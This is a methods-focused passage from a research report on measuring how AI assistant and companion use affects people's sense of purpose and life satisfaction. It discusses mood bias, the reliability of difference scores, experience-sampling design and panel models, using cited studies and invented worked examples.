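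### How a good mood raises ratings of meaning

Mood may also affect the answers themselves. In the first of six studies in *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2006) found that among 568 students, meaning in life correlated at .53 with how good people generally felt and at .36 with how much they valued their goals, how clear those goals were and how well they were going. In the second, 86 students kept diaries for five days and rated the meaning in their lives about two weeks later. Their average good mood during the diary days predicted that rating better (*r* = .54) than their daily ratings of meaning did (*r* = .34).

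King and colleagues tried to change people's mood in three of the studies to find out whether it was the cause, and succeeded in one. In that study, 194 first-year students read and wrote about one of three events: rescuing a lost child and being hailed as a hero, crashing a car and killing a baby, or a student's plans for the day. Half then saw a note warning that mood can affect how people think about their lives. Students who read the happy story without the note rated their lives as more meaningful than those who read it with the note, and more meaningful than all but one of the remaining groups. King and colleagues infer that people rely partly on their feelings when asked whether life has meaning, and do so less when they know where the feelings came from.

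This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The overall effect of mood has a *p*-value of about .07 on the usual test, which misses the conventional .05 threshold, although the effect of the note just passes it. Rescuing a child is also meaningful to imagine, regardless of its effect on mood. Nor have the effects of brief laboratory manipulations of meaning always replicated. FORRT's replication database entry *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life* lists two failed attempts to repeat a 2013 experiment in which King and two colleagues raised ratings of meaning using coherence rather than mood. Edwards et al. (2025), in *Hope as a Meaningful Emotion*, nonetheless treat the effect of mood as established. Hicks and King (2008) found a smaller effect of mood among religious people, so the effect may also vary between groups of users.

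If better mood raises people's ratings of meaning, it would help hide a loss of purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a companion lifts mood by 0.30 SD and each SD of mood adds 0.30 SD to the meaning rating. The better mood would add 0.09 SD to that rating, enough to hide almost all of a real loss of 0.10 SD. If a user's mood worsened for a reason unrelated to the companion, such as a bad week, their rating would fall even if their sense of purpose hadn't changed.

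Asking on several days averages out ordinary good and bad moods, but not a lasting lift in mood from the product itself. Statistically adjusting the meaning score for mood can remove part of a real loss of purpose, because that loss can itself make people sad. It is safer to report the unadjusted effect first, with the adjusted one beside it. A lab could also show the note from the experiment to a random half of respondents, without mentioning AI. If the estimated effect on meaning were more negative among those who saw the note, mood had probably been hiding some of the loss.

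The survey's timing also matters. In another of the six studies, King and colleagues flashed words such as "happy" and "jovial" at students for a fiftieth of a second each. Ratings of meaning rose from 11.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 3 to 21, but mood did not change. Only 42 students took part in the comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to ask users about purpose straight after a chatbot has congratulated them on a productive day.

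### When meaning and happiness move apart

In the diary study, mood accounted for about 77% of the differences between students in daily meaning, but only about 14.5% of the variation from day to day within the same student. Some of the remaining variation must be random error, since only four questions measured each day's meaning. Still, mood and meaning overlap much less when researchers follow one person over time, as a study of AI needs to do, than when they compare people.

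Stress is the best-known case in which people can have a worse mood but a stronger sense of purpose. Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed American adults and found that worry, stress and anxiety were associated with more meaning but less happiness, after controlling for the overlap between the two. Raising children may be similar. Mathew White and Paul Dolan (2009) asked people to reconstruct a day and rate each activity, and found that time with children, like work, was relatively low in pleasure but still felt rewarding. An assistant that took over the tedious parts of parenting or work might improve someone's mood but remove some of what made the day worthwhile.

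These cases mostly show meaning without pleasure, which is the reverse of Dana's situation. Comparisons between countries are closer to hers. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found in data from 132 nations that people in richer countries were more satisfied with life but less likely to say that it had an important purpose or meaning. Differences in religion accounted for much of the gap in meaning. The finding shows that high satisfaction and lower purpose can coexist across whole populations, but we can't infer from it what would happen to one person who became more comfortable, because rich and poor countries differ in so many ways.

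Experiments are more convincing because they change something and measure the effect. When researchers had 1,904 people read either speeches by real authoritarians, including Hitler, or a neutral passage, the speeches worsened mood but raised ratings of meaning in life. Better mood cannot explain the higher ratings, because mood got worse. The result also shows that a higher meaning score is not always a good outcome. One of the abstention experiments discussed later, which is closer to the subject of this report, changed how fully people's psychological needs were met without changing their mood.

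More studies should measure both kinds of well-being together. Ryff and colleagues report that few studies of age, income, gender or race have done so.

### How noisy a difference score is

Subtracting each user's satisfaction score from their purpose score can be an unreliable way to look for divergence, because it removes what the two scores share and keeps the error in both.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than chance. Put both scores in SD units, and suppose that each has reliability *R* and that they correlate at *r*. The variance of the difference between them is 2(1 − *r*), of which 2(1 − *R*) is error. The reliability of the difference is therefore

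(*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If two good scales each have a reliability of .85 and correlate at .70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (.85 − .70) / (1 − .70) = .50, so half of the variation in that difference is measurement error. The reliability of the difference rises to .70 if the scales correlate at only .50, and falls to .25 if they correlate at .80. King and colleagues found a correlation of .80 between good mood and a broad measure of meaning in a sample of 266 adults.

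Measurement error makes the gap between an individual user's purpose and satisfaction scores hard to interpret. With a reliability of .85 on each scale, someone whose purpose and satisfaction were truly equal could easily show a gap of up to 1.07 SD in either direction. If the scales correlate at .70, about five users in six have a gap smaller than that. A lab therefore could not responsibly alert a user, based on one survey, that their purpose had fallen behind their satisfaction. Nor should it rank users by the size of the gap and study the most extreme ones, because many of them would rank that high by chance.

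### Testing whether the two effects differ

Group averages are less noisy than individual gaps because random errors largely cancel out. The strong correlation between the two scores makes individual gaps noisy, but it helps at the group level. Comparing the effects on both scores removes much of the variation they share for reasons unrelated to AI.

Researchers can estimate the effects of AI use on purpose and satisfaction in one model that accounts for both scores coming from the same person. They can then test whether the two effects differ, that is, whether Δ*P* − Δ*S* differs from zero. With complete data and no other variables, this gives the same answer as comparing the two groups' average difference scores. But the joint model also estimates each effect separately, can adjust for people's starting scores, and can use the answers of someone who skipped a question.

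Researchers often conclude that the technology affects one outcome but not the other because only the first effect is statistically significant. The following two invented trials show why this inference is wrong. Each has 1,000 people using AI and 1,000 in a comparison group, and purpose and satisfaction correlate at .70. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, in SD units.

| | Effect on purpose | Effect on satisfaction | Difference between the effects |
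|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | −0.10 ± 0.09 | −0.06 ± 0.09 | −0.04 ± 0.07 |
| Trial B | −0.06 ± 0.09 | +0.04 ± 0.09 | −0.10 ± 0.07 |

In trial A, the fall in purpose was statistically significant and any fall in satisfaction was not, but the two effects may well be the same size, so we can't conclude that AI harms purpose and leaves satisfaction alone. In trial B, neither effect was significant, but the difference between them was. That difference doesn't establish that anyone lost purpose, because the AI might only have made people more satisfied.

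Convincing evidence of divergence therefore requires the intervals for purpose and for the difference to lie below zero, and the interval for satisfaction to rule out any loss large enough to matter. If researchers treat 0.05 SD as the smallest loss that matters and satisfaction truly hasn't changed, they need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling that loss out. A large AI company could recruit that many people, but most university studies could not. Using participants' scores from before the trial would reduce the number needed.

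Differences in reliability between scales create a further problem. Suppose AI use lowered general well-being by 0.20 SD and had no separate effect on purpose. A satisfaction scale with a reliability of .85 would show a fall of about 0.18 SD, while the three-item version of Ryff's purpose scale would show a fall of about 0.11 SD, if its alpha of .33 is a fair guide. Purpose would appear to have fallen less than satisfaction, even though both had fallen equally. Researchers can address this by modelling the factors behind the answers. They first fit a model in which AI use affects only the general factor, Disabato and colleagues' *h*, and then check whether the model fits better when AI use can also affect purpose directly. The second step makes the old dispute less important, because AI use can have a separate effect on purpose even if there is a general factor.

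The argument about gene expression shows what happens when researchers rely on two closely related scales without settling this first. Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported that eudaimonic well-being, but not hedonic well-being, was associated with a healthier pattern of gene activity. Disabato and colleagues cite a reanalysis of data from 84 people in which the two scores correlated at .79, leaving only about 30% of the variation unique to either. *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* reported the eudaimonic link again in two new samples and said that overlap between the scales did not explain the result. *More Questions than Answers* reanalysed one of those samples, of 122 people, and found little support for treating the scales as two factors. A lab studying AI could avoid a similar argument by publishing its scales, model and three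 conditions before collecting data.

### When people change their standards

Even a perfect analysis can miss a loss of purpose if people's idea of a purposeful life changes. When Dana began using the assistant, having a sense of direction may have meant designing a campaign and seeing it through. Eight months later, it might mean finishing the week's list. She could then rate her sense of direction 6 out of 7 both times, even though it had fallen a good deal by her original standard.

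Health researchers call this response shift. They noticed it because some patients kept reporting the same quality of life after their illness had worsened. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) distinguished changes in people's internal standards, in what they value, and in what they take quality of life to mean. Standards can also rise. Lotte, the flight attendant who became a DJ with a chatbot's help, might now expect more of her life and so rate it lower than before.

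Random assignment doesn't solve the problem. If AI use itself changes people's standards, the standards will shift only in the AI group, and the difference between the groups will include that shift.

One check is to ask people at the end of a study to rate their starting point again. Suppose Dana rated her sense of purpose 6 at both the start and the end, but now looks back and gives her first week a 7. By her present standard she has fallen by one point, which her original ratings did not show. This method is unreliable because people tend to reconstruct the past from their beliefs about what must have happened. Someone who has read that AI makes people passive may remember having been more purposeful before. Researchers should ask the comparison group the same question, so that they can at least subtract the nostalgia common to both groups.

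Researchers can avoid relying on users' memory by asking them to rate short descriptions of invented people. Users might read about Sam, who gets through every task on a list but rarely thinks about what the tasks are for, and rate how purposeful Sam's life is, then rate the same description again months later. If the AI group's average rating of Sam rises from 2 to 4 while the comparison group's stays at 2, the AI group has probably lowered its standard for a purposeful life, and its steady ratings of its own purpose could hide a decline. This assumes that people judge themselves and Sam by the same standard, which they may not.

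Researchers can also test for measurement invariance between one survey and the next, as they do between languages. The tests might show that people with the same overall sense of meaning have become more willing to agree that they have clear goals, but can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. Concrete questions, such as those about personal projects, are less vulnerable to such shifts.

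Some changes of standard aren't errors. A man who used to measure his life by promotions and now measures it by time with his daughter hasn't necessarily lowered his standards. The checks can show that a standard has changed, but whether the new one is worse is partly an ethical question, and it is best to ask people why they changed it.

### Reading the pattern of results

The table applies to studies that have a suitable comparison group and estimate the effects on purpose and satisfaction together. "Satisfaction" covers both life satisfaction and mood. If those two change in different directions, each needs a separate interpretation.

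| Purpose | Satisfaction | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady or rises | Divergence, if all three conditions hold | Whether a second purpose scale and people's own projects agree |
| Falls | Falls about as much | A general decline in well-being, or low mood affecting the answers about purpose | Whether the fall in purpose is smaller among people who saw a note about mood |
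| Falls | Falls clearly less | A general decline with a further loss of purpose | Whether unequal reliability explains the gap |
| Falls | No significant effect, and no significant difference between the effects | Undecided | A larger sample |
| Steady | Rises | A more pleasant life with no gain in purpose, or a loss that mood or lower standards conceal | Ratings of invented people, and the note about mood |
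| Rises | Rises | A real benefit, or a better mood raising the meaning score | Whether purpose stays higher after the mood has faded |
| Rises | Steady or falls | Demanding but worthwhile use, as with stress or raising children | What people now find meaningful, and whether it is good for them |
| Steady | Steady | No sizeable average effect, opposite effects in different people, or shifting standards | The width of the intervals, and the results for different groups |

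## Asking people during their days: experience sampling and diaries

If Dana fills in the same questionnaire twice, eight months apart, her answers can show that her sense of purpose fell, but not what she was doing on the days when it was low. Her answers also depend on her memory. *Measuring affect dynamics* explains that people looking back on an experience give too much weight to its most intense and final moments, and that their overall judgements tend to reflect whatever is on their minds. Experience sampling, which clinical researchers call ecological momentary assessment, reduces this problem by asking people brief questions once or several times a day as they go about their lives. Diary studies are similar but usually ask for longer entries, once a day or after particular events.

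### When to send the prompts

Participants usually start by answering longer questionnaires about their lives and practising with a sample prompt. Their phones then prompt them for a week or two.

Prompts at random times give the fairest picture of a day. *Perceived financial well-being and its association with frontostriatal functional connectivity* used a typical schedule. It divided the hours from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. into five blocks of about three hours and sent one message at a random moment in each, at least 30 minutes after the previous one, for a total of 35 prompts in a week. But random prompts rarely coincide with short AI sessions. If someone spends 20 minutes of a 15-hour waking day with a chatbot, only about 2% of random prompts will arrive while they are using it, which is on average less than one of the 35. Researchers therefore have to ask about AI use since the last prompt,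 or take it from the app's logs.

Prompts at a fixed time, such as 9 p.m., suit questions about the day as a whole. However, people can anticipate them, and a bad evening may lower their rating of an otherwise good day.

A third option is to prompt people when they use AI. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 102 people who already used role-play companions to rate their mood with emojis when they logged in and after five and ten minutes of chatting. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) asked people who used chatbots for emotional support to answer 12 questions after each such conversation. These designs record the sessions in detail but not the hours and days without AI, so researchers have nothing to compare the sessions with.

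Prompts sent at the end of an AI session may also miss later effects. In an experiment described in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, people who let AI do the work enjoyed it more at first, but the benefit reversed when they went back to working without AI. A prompt at the end of the AI session would have recorded only the benefit. Studies of AI users would do better to combine prompts at random times with a prompt after a random share of AI sessions and another an hour or two later. The prompts should arrive as phone notifications rather than inside the chatbot, so that they reach people on days they don't open it.

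### What to ask

Kreiss and Schnell (2022), in *Have a good day!*, prompted 62 students in Austria five times a day for a week. The students chose their current activity from a list and rated from 0 to 5 how pleasant it was. They also rated five statements about the activity's meaning (alpha = .87), including "It fits my life task" and "It has a deeper meaning". *Relationship of Momentary Volition to Occupational Experience and Life Perspective* prompted undergraduates about eight times a day and asked about personal causation (roughly, feeling effective), values and interest.

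A prompt for AI users could contain the following questions. At about eight seconds each, they would take roughly a minute.

| Topic | Wording |
|---|---|
| Activity | What were you doing just before this prompt, and who were you with? |
| Pleasantness | It was pleasant. (0–5) |
| Meaning | I experienced it as meaningful. (0–5) |
| Autonomy | I was doing it willingly, for reasons I agree with. (0–5) |
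| Competence | I felt capable at it. (0–5) |
| AI use | Since the last prompt, how long did you use AI, and for what? |
| Displacement | What would you probably have done with that time otherwise? |

The autonomy item mentions reasons because people can willingly do things they don't enjoy, such as finishing a tax return. All the ratings concern the activity, because if a prompt asked Dana five times a day whether her life had direction, she would probably just repeat her previous answer. The questions about AI come last, as in the questionnaires.

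The displacement question, which asks what someone would otherwise have been doing, is the most useful addition for companion users. Dana might report that she talked over her day with the assistant, found it pleasant, and would otherwise have phoned her sister. The last part is a guess, but it is much easier to make than a judgment about how the assistant has affected her life.

### Payment and missed prompts

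Kreiss and Schnell's students answered 85% of their prompts over the week. In *Promoting Psychological Resilience and Well-Being in Youth*, 170 people aged 14 to 25 could receive up to six prompts a day for 30 days. They completed 13,059 prompts, about 43% of the maximum. The two groups differed in other ways, but prompting people during several separate weeks spread over a year is probably more realistic than prompting them for one long stretch.

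Most studies pay participants. Deng and colleagues gave AU$40 in vouchers for taking part, or AU$30 to people who completed only six days. Volpato and colleagues paid between £30 and £39, depending on how many entries people wrote, and emailed reminders every two to four days. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished, and they wrote 92 entries, just under four each when the minimum was three. Paying for each report of an AI conversation gives people a reason to have more of these conversations. A lab should pay people for answering, whether or not they have used AI.

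People are more likely to miss prompts during some activities than others. The students rated sports, music and culture, intimacy and conversation as the most meaningful activities, and people are unlikely to look at their phones during these. If companion users miss prompts when they are with friends but answer them when they are alone with the chatbot, the results will understate how meaningful the rest of their lives is and make the chatbot look too good by comparison. An AI company can partly check for this by using its logs to see whether someone was chatting when they missed a prompt. Researchers should also exclude answers that arrive long after the prompt, because those rely on memory.

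### Whether being asked changes the answers

A week-long study of an AI companion shows how much the questions themselves might matter. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned American adults either to chat for 15 minutes a day with a companion based on GPT-4 or only to answer questions about loneliness. The chat group answered before and after each conversation, and the control group answered once a day. The chat group earned $1 per session and the control group $0.30, with a $15 bonus for completing all seven days. In the chat group 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group. Dropout was higher in the chat group (23% against 14%), but including the people who dropped out gave similar results.

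On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. After chatting, people were also significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

But loneliness fell in the control group too, by about 1.4 points a day. That adds up to 8.5 points between the first day and the last, more than the average fall during a chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People may also report fewer troubles after answering the same questions several times. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have credited the companion with the whole week's improvement.

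There is little sign that the benefit lasted until the next day. The study's estimates imply that the control group's loneliness averaged roughly 36 over the week, about the same as the chat group's level before each chat. Loneliness also did not fall faster from day to day in the chat group than in the control group. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits these figures.

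Asking about loneliness before a chat could also have made people think about it and look for comfort. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which 713 people answered only after the chat. Those who had talked to the companion scored 11.3 points lower on loneliness than those given a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. In a similar experiment where people also answered beforehand, the gap after the chat was 9.6 points, so the earlier question had not created the effect.

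A study of purpose needs a similar check, because someone who is asked five times a day whether they are doing anything meaningful may start to choose their activities differently. Researchers could give a randomly chosen group only the questionnaires at the start and end, then compare the change in its purpose scores with the change among people who also received prompts.

### Separating heavy users from heavy days

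With repeated answers, researchers can test whether people who use AI a lot find their days less meaningful than other people do, and separately whether the same person finds a day less meaningful when they use AI more than usual (a within-person effect). A single survey mixes these two questions together.

For one person on day *t*, let *M*ₜ be the meaning rating, *U*ₜ the hours of AI use and *Ū* that person's average daily use. The model is

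*M*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *Ū* + *w* × (*U*ₜ − *Ū*) + *p* + *e*ₜ

Here *b* compares people with different average use, and *w* compares a person's heavier and lighter days. The term *p* is the person's lasting difference from others with the same average use, and *e*ₜ is whatever else affected that day. A lagged version adds the previous day's use:

*M*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *Ū* + *w* × (*U*ₜ − *Ū*) + *l* × (*U*ₜ₋₁ − *Ū*) + *p* + *e*ₜ

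The table shows invented data for three people. Monday's use is there only because Tuesday's rating might depend on it.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average, Tue–Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: hours of AI | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ruth: meaning (0–10) | | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dana: hours of AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dana: meaning (0–10) | | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Femi: hours of AI | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
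| Femi: meaning (0–10) | | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the 12 ratings are treated as if they came from 12 different people, they show almost no relationship with AI use, falling by 0.1 points for each hour. In the model, people who average an extra hour of use have average meaning ratings one point lower (*b* = −1). But each person's rating is half a point higher for each hour above their usual level (*w* = +0.5), and half a point lower the day after (*l* = −0.5). In these data, an extra hour of AI makes that day feel more meaningful and the next day less so, with no net gain, but a study that looked only at the same day would have reported a benefit.

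People whose lives already feel empty may use AI more, so the negative *b* doesn't show that AI lowers meaning. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences such as personality, age and occupation, but it doesn't remove causes that change from day to day. A deadline could lead all three people to use more AI, give them a sense of purpose that day and leave them exhausted the next. Low meaning today could also lead to more AI use today and low meaning tomorrow. Researchers usually add the previous day's rating to the lagged model to allow for this, although that adjustment is somewhat biased when each person provides only a few days of ratings.

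The model above uses the same *w* for everyone, which may be wrong. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) prompted 63 adolescents about their social media use and estimated its effect on each one separately. After browsing passively, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and the rest felt no different. An AI study that prompts each participant often enough can also let *w* vary between people.

*Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* made day-to-day comparisons among 173 American employees over ten days. On days with more AI-supported work, they were more likely to see that work as a challenge that could help them grow. Seeing work this way is a plausible early step towards greater purpose, though the employees themselves judged both the amount of AI-supported work and its challenge.

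### How many prompts a stable average needs

One rating says little about a person's usual level, because people's activities change throughout the day. If a share *ρ* of the variation in ratings lies between people, the average of *k* answers has a reliability of

*ρ* / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*)

With *ρ* = .40 and 14 answers, the reliability is .40 / (.40 + .60/14), or about .90. Kreiss and Schnell found that 38% of the variation in momentary meaning came from differences between people, but only 14% of the variation in pleasantness did. Applying the formula to their figures gives the following reliabilities.

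| Answers per person | Meaning | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .75 | .45 |
| 14 | .90 | .70 |
| 30 | .95 | .83 |
| 56 | .97 | .90 |

Measuring pleasantness therefore takes about four times as many answers as measuring meaning with the same reliability. A study designed around meaning alone could measure mood poorly and lead researchers to misjudge whether the two had diverged. The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but two answers from the same afternoon tend to be alike, so 14 answers spread over two weeks are better than 14 in three days.

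A reliability of .90 still isn't enough to detect a modest change in one user. With the spread of ratings in Kreiss and Schnell's data, the difference between two 14-answer averages from the same person would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points on the six-point scale, nearly as large as the standard deviation between people. As with questionnaires, the method is much better at detecting changes in groups.

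### What AI users have reported

No published study appears to have asked people how meaningful moments in their day felt while tracking their AI use. The studies of companions have sampled mood or loneliness instead. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) had companion users log their emotions for 14 days, including how much control they felt, but feeling in control of an emotion is different from directing one's life. A UK AI Security Institute trial and a Stanford abstention study, both discussed later, included daily ratings within larger experiments.

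In Deng and colleagues' study, mood tended to rise during each day's chats, but over the week it fell among the 12 people whose main difficulty was social anxiety. A product team looking only at sessions would have seen the daily improvement and missed the decline.

The evidence for the decline is weak. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers tested different stretches of the week for different groups, which makes chance findings more likely. They also report a significant rise in depression (*p* = .040) among ten mildly distressed people in the week after they stopped using the companions, but the test statistic (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to a *p*-value of about .29.

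Studies of older technologies give a rough idea of what sampling meaning might reveal. Kreiss and Schnell's students rated watching television at 3.84 out of 5 for pleasantness but only 1.61 for meaning, the lowest of any activity. They rated studying as less pleasant (2.62) but more meaningful (2.93). If evening chats with a companion resembled television and replaced conversations, which scored 4.33 for pleasantness and 3.01 for meaning, people would lose a lot of meaning and only a little pleasure. Nobody has measured how pleasant or meaningful such chats are. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2013) texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks and found that the more they used Facebook between two texts, the worse they felt at the second. That study measured mood and life satisfaction rather than meaning, and social media differs from AI, but the same design would work for AI.

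Researchers could also ask people how competent they feel. In *What makes a workday meaningful?*, 114 employees made 545 diary entries, and they found their work more meaningful when they felt competent and their tasks seemed significant. So an assistant that makes Dana feel less capable of doing her own work might also make her workdays less meaningful.

The diary and interview study by Beacock and colleagues had more favourable results, partly because its method was different. In 2025, participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI that they found noteworthy, good or bad. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours, sometimes with a friend or relative present, which could reveal discrepancies between the two accounts. Participants said AI helped them complete tasks, think clearly, handle emotions and deal with other people, and less often helped them deal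 with institutions.

Rhonda, an American business owner, said that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%. But a chatbot had promised her an investor presentation and, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. Another participant, Lila, kept getting stuck revising work emails with AI and then berated herself for wasting time. Three chosen episodes can't show how common such moments are. Prompting participants at random times could have measured that, but would probably have missed Rhonda's judgement that her life as a whole had opened up.

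### Why a slow loss of direction is hard to catch

People's overall sense of purpose is only partly an accumulation of momentary experiences, although *Momentary PERMA*, which adapts the five-part model of well-being to single moments, treats overall judgements of well-being this way. Kreiss and Schnell also measured how meaningful the students found their lives in general. Their figures imply a correlation of about .60 between that score and a student's average momentary meaning, after allowing for the noise in single ratings. The two are related, but someone can find many moments worthwhile without seeing an overall purpose in them.

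Dana could be such a person. She might feel capable as she finishes each task on the assistant's list, and find most of the tasks reasonably meaningful because the charity does good work. But she has lost a sense of where her own work is going, and her answers from any single afternoon wouldn't show that.

The within-person model can also miss a slow decline, because it compares each day with the person's own average over the study. If eight months of AI use has gradually lowered that average, the comparison won't show the loss. The day-to-day effect could even be positive throughout the decline. Angela, a participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A week of prompts could record whom she talked to, but it would have started too late to show that change.

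Researchers can repeat a week of prompts every few months and ask about purpose in life at the start of each round. A user's average rating might fall from one round to the next even if days of heavy AI use always felt better than days of light use. Researchers would still need a comparison group to attribute that fall to AI.

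## Following users for months: surveys and panels

The cheapest method is to survey many people once and compare heavier AI users with lighter ones, or companion users with everyone else. One survey can reach thousands of people in a week and show which groups are doing badly, but it can't show whether those groups were doing badly before they started using AI. For that, researchers need a panel, in which the same people answer the same questions several times.

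### What a single survey can show

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This association was stronger among those who chatted more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Across all users, however, those who used the platform more intensively tended to have higher well-being.

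The well-being score averages six items, on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. None measures purpose, although the thriving inventory they come from has items that do. The score could therefore have missed a loss of purpose among contented users.

The measures of AI use have problems too. Only 11.8% of people chose companionship as their main use, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with their chatbots in their own words. A survey that allows only one main use will put many companion users in the comparison group. "Intensive use" is also partly a measure of enthusiasm. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists the seven questions behind the score, and only one is about time spent chatting. Others are about whether people are proud to tell others about their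 chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Someone who is cheerful, or who tends to agree with survey statements, would score high on both intensity and well-being.

The survey also can't establish whether low well-being or chatbot use came first. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, so their low well-being may have come before the chatbot. Stanford HAI's news article about the survey nevertheless presents loneliness as a possible effect of chatbot use in its headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

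A larger sample doesn't separate cause from effect. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that these people were lonelier than the others. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use affected people's social lives, or something else explained both. A possible common cause is having no trusted adult outside the family, which was strongly associated with having no friendships of any kind and could also make a teenager more willing to confide in a chatbot.

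Survey results differ on whether using AI companions is associated with higher or lower well-being. Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults in which users had higher well-being than non-users, especially if they were lonely.

People's sense of meaning might also affect how they regard AI companions. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Participants answered the presence items of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, then chatted for 15 minutes with a companion on the Replika app. Among those with medium or high meaning scores, people who believed that AI can think and plan were more likely to see the companion as a possible source of inspiration and growth. Among those with low scores, the belief made no clear difference. But the difference between the two groups was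 not significant (*p* = .116), and this was the most promising of eight such tests, so the pattern is only a hypothesis. If it is right, companion users could have a stronger sense of purpose than other people simply because purposeful people are more open to companions.

### Separating lasting differences from changes

The standard way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged model, which uses people's answers in one wave to predict their answers in the next. Let *P*ₜ be someone's purpose score at wave *t* and *U*ₜ their AI use, both in SD units. The model is

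*P*ₜ = *a* × *P*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *U*ₜ₋₁ + error

*U*ₜ = *c* × *U*ₜ₋₁ + *d* × *P*ₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how far purpose and use persist from wave to wave. The coefficients *b* and *d* can both be negative at once. A negative *b* means that people who used more AI at one wave had less purpose at the next than their earlier purpose score would have predicted. A negative *d* means that people with less purpose went on to use more AI.

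Unfortunately, lasting differences between people can produce both results when neither effect exists. Suppose that 60% of the variation in AI use, and 60% of the variation in purpose, comes from stable differences between people, and that these stable parts correlate at −.50, perhaps because people with unfulfilling jobs use more AI. The rest is random variation from wave to wave, and nobody's AI use affects their purpose. Purpose then correlates with itself at .60 from one wave to the next. Use and purpose correlate at .60 × −.50 = −.30, whether researchers compare them in the same wave or in different ones. From these correlations, the model estimates

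*b* = (−.30 − .60 × −.30) / (1 − .30²) = −.12 / .91 = −0.13

The estimate of *d* is also −0.13. Researchers would report a vicious circle in which AI use lowers purpose and low purpose leads to more AI use, although neither effect is present in the data. This happens because a single earlier purpose score measures a person's usual level imprecisely, so the estimated effect of AI use includes some of the differences between people that the score misses.

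The random-intercept version of the model avoids this by estimating each person's usual levels of use and purpose, then applying the two equations only to departures from those levels. In the example, it would estimate *b* and *d* at about zero. For Dana, it would test whether her purpose was lower than usual some months after she had used AI more than usual. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (2026) explains that the two versions can give different results about which effects exist, whether they are positive or negative, and which is larger. A lab should therefore check which version a panel study used before reading its results.

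The random-intercept model needs at least three waves, so a study that surveys people only at the start and the end can't use it. Two waves of two measures provide ten variances and covariances, but the model has 13 unknowns. Three waves provide 21, enough for the 20 unknowns in the usual version.

Even with enough waves, the model, like the day-to-day comparisons described earlier, doesn't remove causes that change during the study, such as a divorce, and can miss a gradual decline. A latent change model suits Dana's case better. It estimates how much each person's use and purpose changed over the study, and tests whether purpose fell more among people whose use grew more. It doesn't remove causes like a divorce either, so researchers should ask about major life events in every wave.

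### Expected effects and the gap between waves

Cross-lagged effects are usually small. Ulrich Orth and colleagues (2022) examined the distribution of published estimates and proposed calling 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large. These values are small compared with the effects in laboratory experiments, partly because the model already uses people's earlier scores to predict their later ones. The effects can also build up over several waves. If *a* is .60 and *b* is −0.07, someone whose AI use stays 1 SD above its usual level will be 0.07 SD below their usual purpose at the next wave, and will eventually settle about 0.18 SD below it (0.07 / (1 − .60)).

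Detecting small effects requires a large panel. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *b*, roughly (2.8 / *b*)² people must complete the study. That is about 540 people for an effect of 0.12, 1,600 for 0.07 and 8,700 for 0.03. The random-intercept model often requires more people because it excludes differences between people and uses only the smaller changes within each person.

The size of the estimate also depends on how far apart the waves are. Suppose that each extra SD of AI use in one month lowers purpose by 0.05 SD the next month, that 80% of any departure from usual use or purpose lasts into the following month, and that purpose doesn't affect use. With waves *k* months apart, researchers would find an effect of *k* × −0.05 × .80^(*k* − 1).

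| Gap between waves | Estimated effect of use on purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.05 |
| 2 months | −0.08 |
| 4 months | −0.10 |
| 6 months | −0.10 |
| 12 months | −0.05 |
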